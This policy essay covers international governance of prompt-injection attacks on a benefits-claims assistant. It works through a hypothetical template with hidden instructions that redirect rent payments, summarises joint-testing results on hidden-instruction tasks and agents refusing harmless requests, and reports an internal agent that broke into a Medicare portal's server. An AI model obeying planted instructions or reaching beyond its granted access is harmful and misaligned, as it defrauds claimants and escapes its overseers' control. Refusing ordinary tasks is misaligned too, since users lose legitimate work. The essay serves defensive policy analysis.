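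The companies have since accepted deadlines, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates make the agreement easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has named an auditor, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

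Firms have more reason to keep their safety promises when breaking them has legal consequences. In California, the attorney general can already seek penalties from a large frontier developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. Developers can respond by promising less, as they can with claims audits, so the law also needs to set a minimum that every framework must meet.

### Incentives for the benefits assistant

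The benefits office can act through its contract before any of these laws takes effect. Besides holding back part of the fee and requiring automatic compensation, it can keep the right to end the contract if the contractor conceals a successful attack. A contractor that reports an attack within a day should keep its fee while it fixes the problem, so that the contract does not penalize reporting.

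The government's most useful contribution would be a shared laboratory that tests claims assistants at low cost, with inspectors who can send planted letters without notice. It should reserve large fines for large providers and for concealment. If small contractors still can't afford adequate defences, the government could temporarily pay part of the cost. But it should pay only after an assistant passes the test, so that the money buys better defences and not just more documents.

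## Coordinating against attacks that cross borders

The benefits office can withhold money from its contractor, but it has no similar power over an attacker abroad. Suppose a fraud ring in state A puts a free template for tenancy letters on a website. Landlords in state B use it to write to the benefits office, unaware that the file contains hidden instructions to redirect payments. The contractor works in state B, but the company that supplies its model runs it in state C. Over one weekend, the assistant reads 60 of these letters, and caseworkers approve two of its drafts that send claimants' rent to a bank account in state A.

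The authorities need five things, and no single state can supply them all.

| Need | Who needs it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Other offices that may receive the template, at home and abroad | The office and the contractor, through state B's incident response team |
| Logs | The contractor and state B's response team | The contractor for letters and drafts, and the model's provider in state C for its own records |
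| A fix | The office, and everyone else who uses the same model | The contractor for tools and filters, and the provider in state C for the model |
| Evidence | Prosecutors in state A or B | The website's host, the bank and the model's provider, usually under a court order |
| Attribution | State B's government | Police and intelligence services, mostly in state A |

The logs that a response team needs and the evidence that a court needs may be the same files. The team can work from a copy that the provider emails within the hour, but the court will want proof of where the file came from and who has handled it. Officials in state C have little reason to hurry over either request, because nobody there has lost money, and officials in state A may not want to investigate at all.

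The case combines four problems that call for different instruments.

| Problem | In this case | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Differing standards | State B cannot tell what a certificate from state C is worth | Mutual recognition and joint testing |
| Slow warning | Offices elsewhere keep reading the template | Networks of incident response teams |
| Criminal jurisdiction | The suspects, victims and records are in three states | Cybercrime treaties |
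| State-backed attackers | State A runs or protects the ring | Attribution, sanctions and better defences |

### Recognising certificates from other countries

If the contractor sells the assistant in ten countries and each demands its own $60,000 assessment, the contractor pays $600,000. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the others' certificates, so the contractor pays once. EU certification schemes already work this way among member states.

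The best-known precedent beyond the EU is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which covers conventional security products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its roughly 30 member countries share a catalogue of security requirements and an evaluation method. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. The issuers periodically inspect one another's schemes.

Members, which do not include China or Russia, recognise each other's certificates only within limits. Until 2014 they recognised evaluations up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. They then lowered the limit to the second level, which tests resistance to attackers with basic skills and resources. Products evaluated against a detailed profile that members have written together are exempt from the lower limit. A member can also refuse to recognise a certificate on national security grounds.

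Language systems would strain such an arrangement further. A firewall does much the same job in Paris and Tokyo, but the assistant reads letters in the local language, applies local benefit rules and depends on local caseworkers to check its drafts. A certificate based on English letters is therefore weak evidence of how well the assistant handles Japanese ones.

States would therefore do better to recognise each other's test results than each other's verdicts. State B could accept a foreign laboratory's results for the model and filters, then test the assistant on its own languages and rules. If each local test cost $10,000, testing for ten countries would cost the contractor $150,000, assuming the first country's full assessment covered its local conditions. This works only if laboratories report the same details, including the version tested, the attacker's budget and the raw counts.

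Mutual recognition of test results also lets a contractor choose the most lenient certifier in any member state. To guard against this, members could send every laboratory the same deliberately weakened assistant each year and stop recognising results from laboratories that failed to break it.

### What joint testing has found

Governments have begun to compare their methods through an international network. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, according to the CADE Project's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, and the nine other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States.

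The network has run three joint testing exercises. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents and is the most similar to the benefits assistant. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that every member except the United States took part in it.

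In the part of the exercise that Singapore led, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and about a quarter came from public collections of hidden-instruction attacks. In such an attack, an agent might open a file for its user and find an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. People judged whether each agent had behaved safely.

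The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language. The smaller one averaged 23%. In the previous exercise, which used conversations instead of tools, the best results reached about 99%, and even the worst category, prompt injection, scored higher than the best overall agent results. Seah and colleagues caution that the two exercises used different models and tasks.

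These pass rates do not show how often attacks succeeded, because an agent failed a hidden-instruction task if it either obeyed the instruction or refused the user's harmless request. Some agents copied a planted instruction as ordinary text, which counted as safe even though they may not have understood it. In English, agents also failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

The samples were also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points if the tasks behave like independent samples, so a five-point gap between two languages is weak evidence of a real difference. The exercise found no consistent pattern across languages, which is a reason for state B to test the assistant in the languages its claimants use instead of assuming that English results carry over.

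UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* used both humans and two language models to judge the agents' behaviour. The models disagreed with the human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. When one task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the models classified the request as harmless. If two countries use different automatic judges, their certificates may differ for that reason alone.

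A separate part of the exercise measured how well two open models could hack, which is little evidence of how well they resist planted text. The models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Such faults are another source of false differences, because a country with a badly configured test could underestimate what a model can do.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. The guidance explicitly excludes red-teaming and tests of agents, the two things the benefits office needs most. Members plan more guidance, with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

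That article also describes a proposal from Canada's institute that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as what they learn about jailbreaks. This is sensible for public reports, but the members would still need a private way to exchange working attacks. A shared set of secret letters in nine languages would help benefits offices more than another document on good practice.

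### Passing on a warning

Most countries have a national incident response team, which receives reports of attacks, checks them, warns likely victims and helps contain the damage. A 2016 EU law joined the member states' teams into a network, and ENISA provides its secretariat. The teams exchange information about incidents and can ask each other for help. They mark sensitive messages with colour labels that show how widely recipients may share them.

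In the template case, the contractor would report the letters to state B's team on Saturday. The team would remove claimants' names and send the other teams a description of the template and the drafts it produces. Those teams would ask their own benefits offices to search recent mail, while state C's team called the model's provider.

Conventional warnings often list things that a computer can match exactly, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, but a planted instruction no longer matches once someone rewords it. A useful warning should therefore include a check that also catches reworded versions, such as flagging any new bank account that appears only in a landlord's letter.

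The best recent evidence on how long warnings take comes from Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. The portal was ordinary software, not a language system, but the incident crossed a border and involved an AI company, a government agency and a late warning.

The Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent found a way to run commands on the server and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

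| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices and documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI notifies Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Australia's prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. The delay therefore mattered beyond one portal, because nobody could check those systems for this intruder until somebody knew about the intrusion.

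A duty to notify foreign victims within 72 hours of discovery would have saved about 26 of the 92 days. Better coordination inside the Australian government might have saved most of the last nine days. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. Neither measure would have shortened the longest delay, which ended only when OpenAI searched back through billions of test and training runs.

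This is one case, and an unusual one, because the company whose agent caused the breach also reported it, which a fraud ring wouldn't do. But the numbers give an idea of how much harm a delay can do. If the ring sent 20 letters a day and 1% of them worked, in 83 days without a warning it would send 1,660 letters and divert about 17 payments. A warning after three days would limit it to 60 letters and probably one payment at most.

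Each government could fix part of this cheaply by publishing one contact address for AI incidents and staffing it day and night. The benefits office could also require its contractor to get the model's provider, wherever it is based, to promise to search its logs within a day of receiving a report of an attack.

### Catching the attacker

Cybercrime treaties oblige members to criminalize similar acts, so that a suspect cannot escape prosecution through a gap in one country's law. They also give police and prosecutors ways to obtain evidence from abroad.

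The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is the most widely used cybercrime treaty. Papua New Guinea became its 82nd party in May 2026, and 13 more states have invitations to join, according to the CADE Project's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

If all three states in the template case were parties, state B's police could call a contact point in state C at any hour and ask it to have the provider's logs preserved. The convention requires preservation for at least 60 days, to give state B time to send a formal request for disclosure. Without preservation, a provider that deletes logs after 30 days could destroy the evidence before the request arrived. State A would have to extradite the suspects or, if it refused because they were its own citizens, consider prosecuting them itself.

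Formal requests can take months. The newer Second Additional Protocol lets investigators directly ask foreign registrars who registered a website and foreign companies for subscriber details, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts second additional protocol on electronic evidence*. It also provides for rapid help in emergencies. The Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX* lists joint investigation teams and safeguards for personal data among the protocol's other provisions.

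Governments have been quicker to sign the protocol than to ratify it. The Council of Europe's *Milestones* lists 22 signatories on the opening day in May 2022 and 30 more since. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and Costa Rica was the fourth country to ratify, according to the CADE Project's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. EU countries have their own faster route under a regulation on electronic evidence, which took effect on 18 August 2026, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Σε ισχύ ο κανονισμός ΕΕ για ηλεκτρονικά αποδεικτικά στοιχεία σε ποινικές έρευνες* (2026).

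The treaty's drafters did not have planted instructions in mind. The fraud ring's conduct fits the offence of computer-related fraud well enough, because the ring tampers with a system's input to obtain money. A landlord who plants an instruction out of spite and gains nothing is a harder case, because the landlord has not broken into a computer and a caseworker approved the change to the record. National legislators could settle this by making it an offence to plant instructions with intent to cause an unauthorised change, with an exception for good-faith testers.

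A second treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, could eventually cover states that have not joined the Budapest Convention. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it will take effect once 40 states have joined, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it, and the United States had not signed (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*).

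The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows how reservations can weaken a treaty. Azerbaijan will treat interference with data as a crime only if it causes serious harm, so an attacker there who cost one claimant $30 a week might escape that charge. Vietnam will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with states that do the same.

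Civil-liberties groups object mainly to the convention's reach. Its rules on sharing electronic evidence cover any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, including crimes that have nothing to do with computers. A government that imprisons its critics for five years could ask another state for a dissident's emails. The other state may refuse if it believes the request is meant to punish political opinions, but it does not have to. The convention also does not require states to exempt security researchers, so a volunteer who tests the assistant from abroad could face prosecution.

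Governments are already discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. China also wants companies to face possible liability if they should have known that their technical support was helping criminals. Russia's draft covers extremism, the criminal use of AI and a catch-all offence for other harmful acts online. In January 2026, member states failed to agree on civil society's role in the meetings that oversee the convention.

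The UK has proposed two questions to ask before adding an offence: whether the convention is insufficient, and whether other treaties leave a real gap. By that test, the template case doesn't justify a new international crime. Existing offences cover most of it, and Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention's neutral wording can already apply to new technologies. Investigators lack quick access to records, which a broader list of crimes would not provide.

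### States as attackers and as partners

A treaty helps little if state A's own security service planted the template. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have all signed the UN convention, but no government is likely to hand over its own officers. State B can publicly name the attacker, impose sanctions or expel diplomats, but it first needs to know who was responsible. Planted text offers few clues, because anyone can have a public model write it in any style. Investigators may be able to trace a fraud ring through its bank account, but a spy who only wants case files doesn't need one.

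For state-backed attacks, state B should spend more on defences that work whoever the attacker is, such as a second approval for new bank accounts. Identifying the attacker is worthwhile, but it should come after the fix.

Rival states might still share some attack data, because both lose money to fraud rings and a prompt that defeats one country's assistant may defeat the other's. But a working attack is also a weapon, so an intelligence service that had found a good one would want to keep it secret. A government also has reason to distrust a rival's warning, which might be false or meant to reveal how the receiving government's systems respond.

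Technical contacts can survive bad political relations. APCERT, an association of computer emergency response teams in the Asia-Pacific region, has long included teams from China, Taiwan, Japan and Australia, and it runs joint drills. This is a precedent for exchanging descriptions of criminal attacks on civilian systems, but it does not show that governments would exchange attacks they could use for spying.

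The political institutions are moving apart, a trend Brookings describes in the title of *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In July 2026, governments signed an agreement to create a global AI organisation, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month with the Chinese government present, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Neither China nor any of the eight belongs to the ten-member testing network. The United States has said it will use that network to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST.

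A realistic exchange between the two groups would start small. Response teams could share descriptions of attacks by criminals, without the exact wording, and check every warning before acting on it.

### Models that nobody can recall

The template case assumes that a provider in state C can improve the model for all its customers. If the contractor had built the assistant on an open-weight model, no company could do that. The developer could publish a better version, but it could not replace the copies already running. Attackers could also study their own copy for as long as they liked without a provider noticing.

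Open weights have advantages for state B. If the contractor runs the model in state B, the logs stay under that state's law, and nobody has to request them from state C. The model does not change without notice, so test results stay valid for longer. The contractor can also retrain the model without waiting for a foreign supplier.

Coordination can shorten the time people keep using a flawed copy of a model. Governments could maintain a shared public list of known weaknesses by model version, as they do for ordinary software. Websites that distribute models could put a warning on the download page and notify the accounts that had downloaded the file. If 500 organisations ran a flawed model and half of those remaining replaced it each month, about 16 would still be running it after five months. Contracts can require deployers to follow the list, which would get some of the remaining organisations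 to replace the model.

Response teams could also publish filters and checks that work with any model, such as a rule that blocks unverified bank accounts.

Testing before release matters most for these models, because a release cannot be undone. The testing network cannot arrange such testing for Chinese models without China's cooperation, and banning models by origin would not remove copies in other countries. No agreement would stop a criminal from keeping an old version to develop attacks, so defenders should assume that every released model stays available to attackers.

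### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
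- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

The proposal is mainly about humans losing control of very advanced AI, so it may do nothing for a claimant whose rent goes to the wrong account. The guardrails on incidents and independent checks could help, but only if they cover finished products as well as the developers of leading models. Burnham's announcement also mentioned a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the British benefits ministry, which shows that benefits offices are real targets. The attack appeared to have involved AI tools, but investigators had not finished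 their work, and the announcement did not describe it as an attack on a language system.

The G20 could bring in countries that the testing network leaves out, including China, India and Brazil. But it works by consensus and cannot penalise a member that ignores a promise. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the UK can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Because those two countries are rivals, a text that both accept will probably be general.

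Britain could make the compact more useful by adding two promises. Each member would name a contact for AI incidents who answers at any hour, and would warn another member within 72 hours of learning that a system there is at risk. Neither promise requires members to agree about superhuman AI, and an outsider could check the first by telephoning the contact.

### A treaty, a club or technical cooperation

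| Approach | Strength | Weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Creates legal duties, including duties to preserve and hand over evidence | Takes years, and reservations can hollow it out | Criminal investigations |
| Club of willing states | Can set common rules and exclude members that break them | Leaves out the states most likely to shelter attackers | Warnings and mutual recognition |
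| Technical cooperation | Starts quickly and needs little political agreement | Binds nobody | Test methods and descriptions of attacks |

The record so far favours starting with technical cooperation. The testing network held its first joint exercise in the month it was founded, whereas the UN convention had only three of the 40 ratifications it needs two years after adoption. But a treaty can compel a company to hand over records, which joint tests cannot do. Technical work can also be slow. The network's guidance took twenty months and still omits agents.

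A new treaty on attacks against language systems would be a poor use of diplomats' time. It would compete with two existing conventions, and negotiators would have to define attacks that change every few months. States that want better criminal cooperation can ratify the Second Additional Protocol and update their fraud laws.

A club of states is the better choice for warnings and certificates. Its members could begin with benefits offices, tax offices and hospitals, because these run similar systems and do not compete for customers. To join, a state would have to staff a contact point, share attacks on its own systems and accept inspections of its laboratories. A member that took information without sharing any would lose access. Poorer countries should get help with the cost, because attackers who fail in one country will soon try the same template in another with weaker defences.

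If states B and C belonged to such a club, the other offices could have the warning by Monday and the provider could begin its search the same day. The two claimants would still depend on state A to freeze the bank account. State B's office should therefore repay them at once and try to recover the money afterwards.
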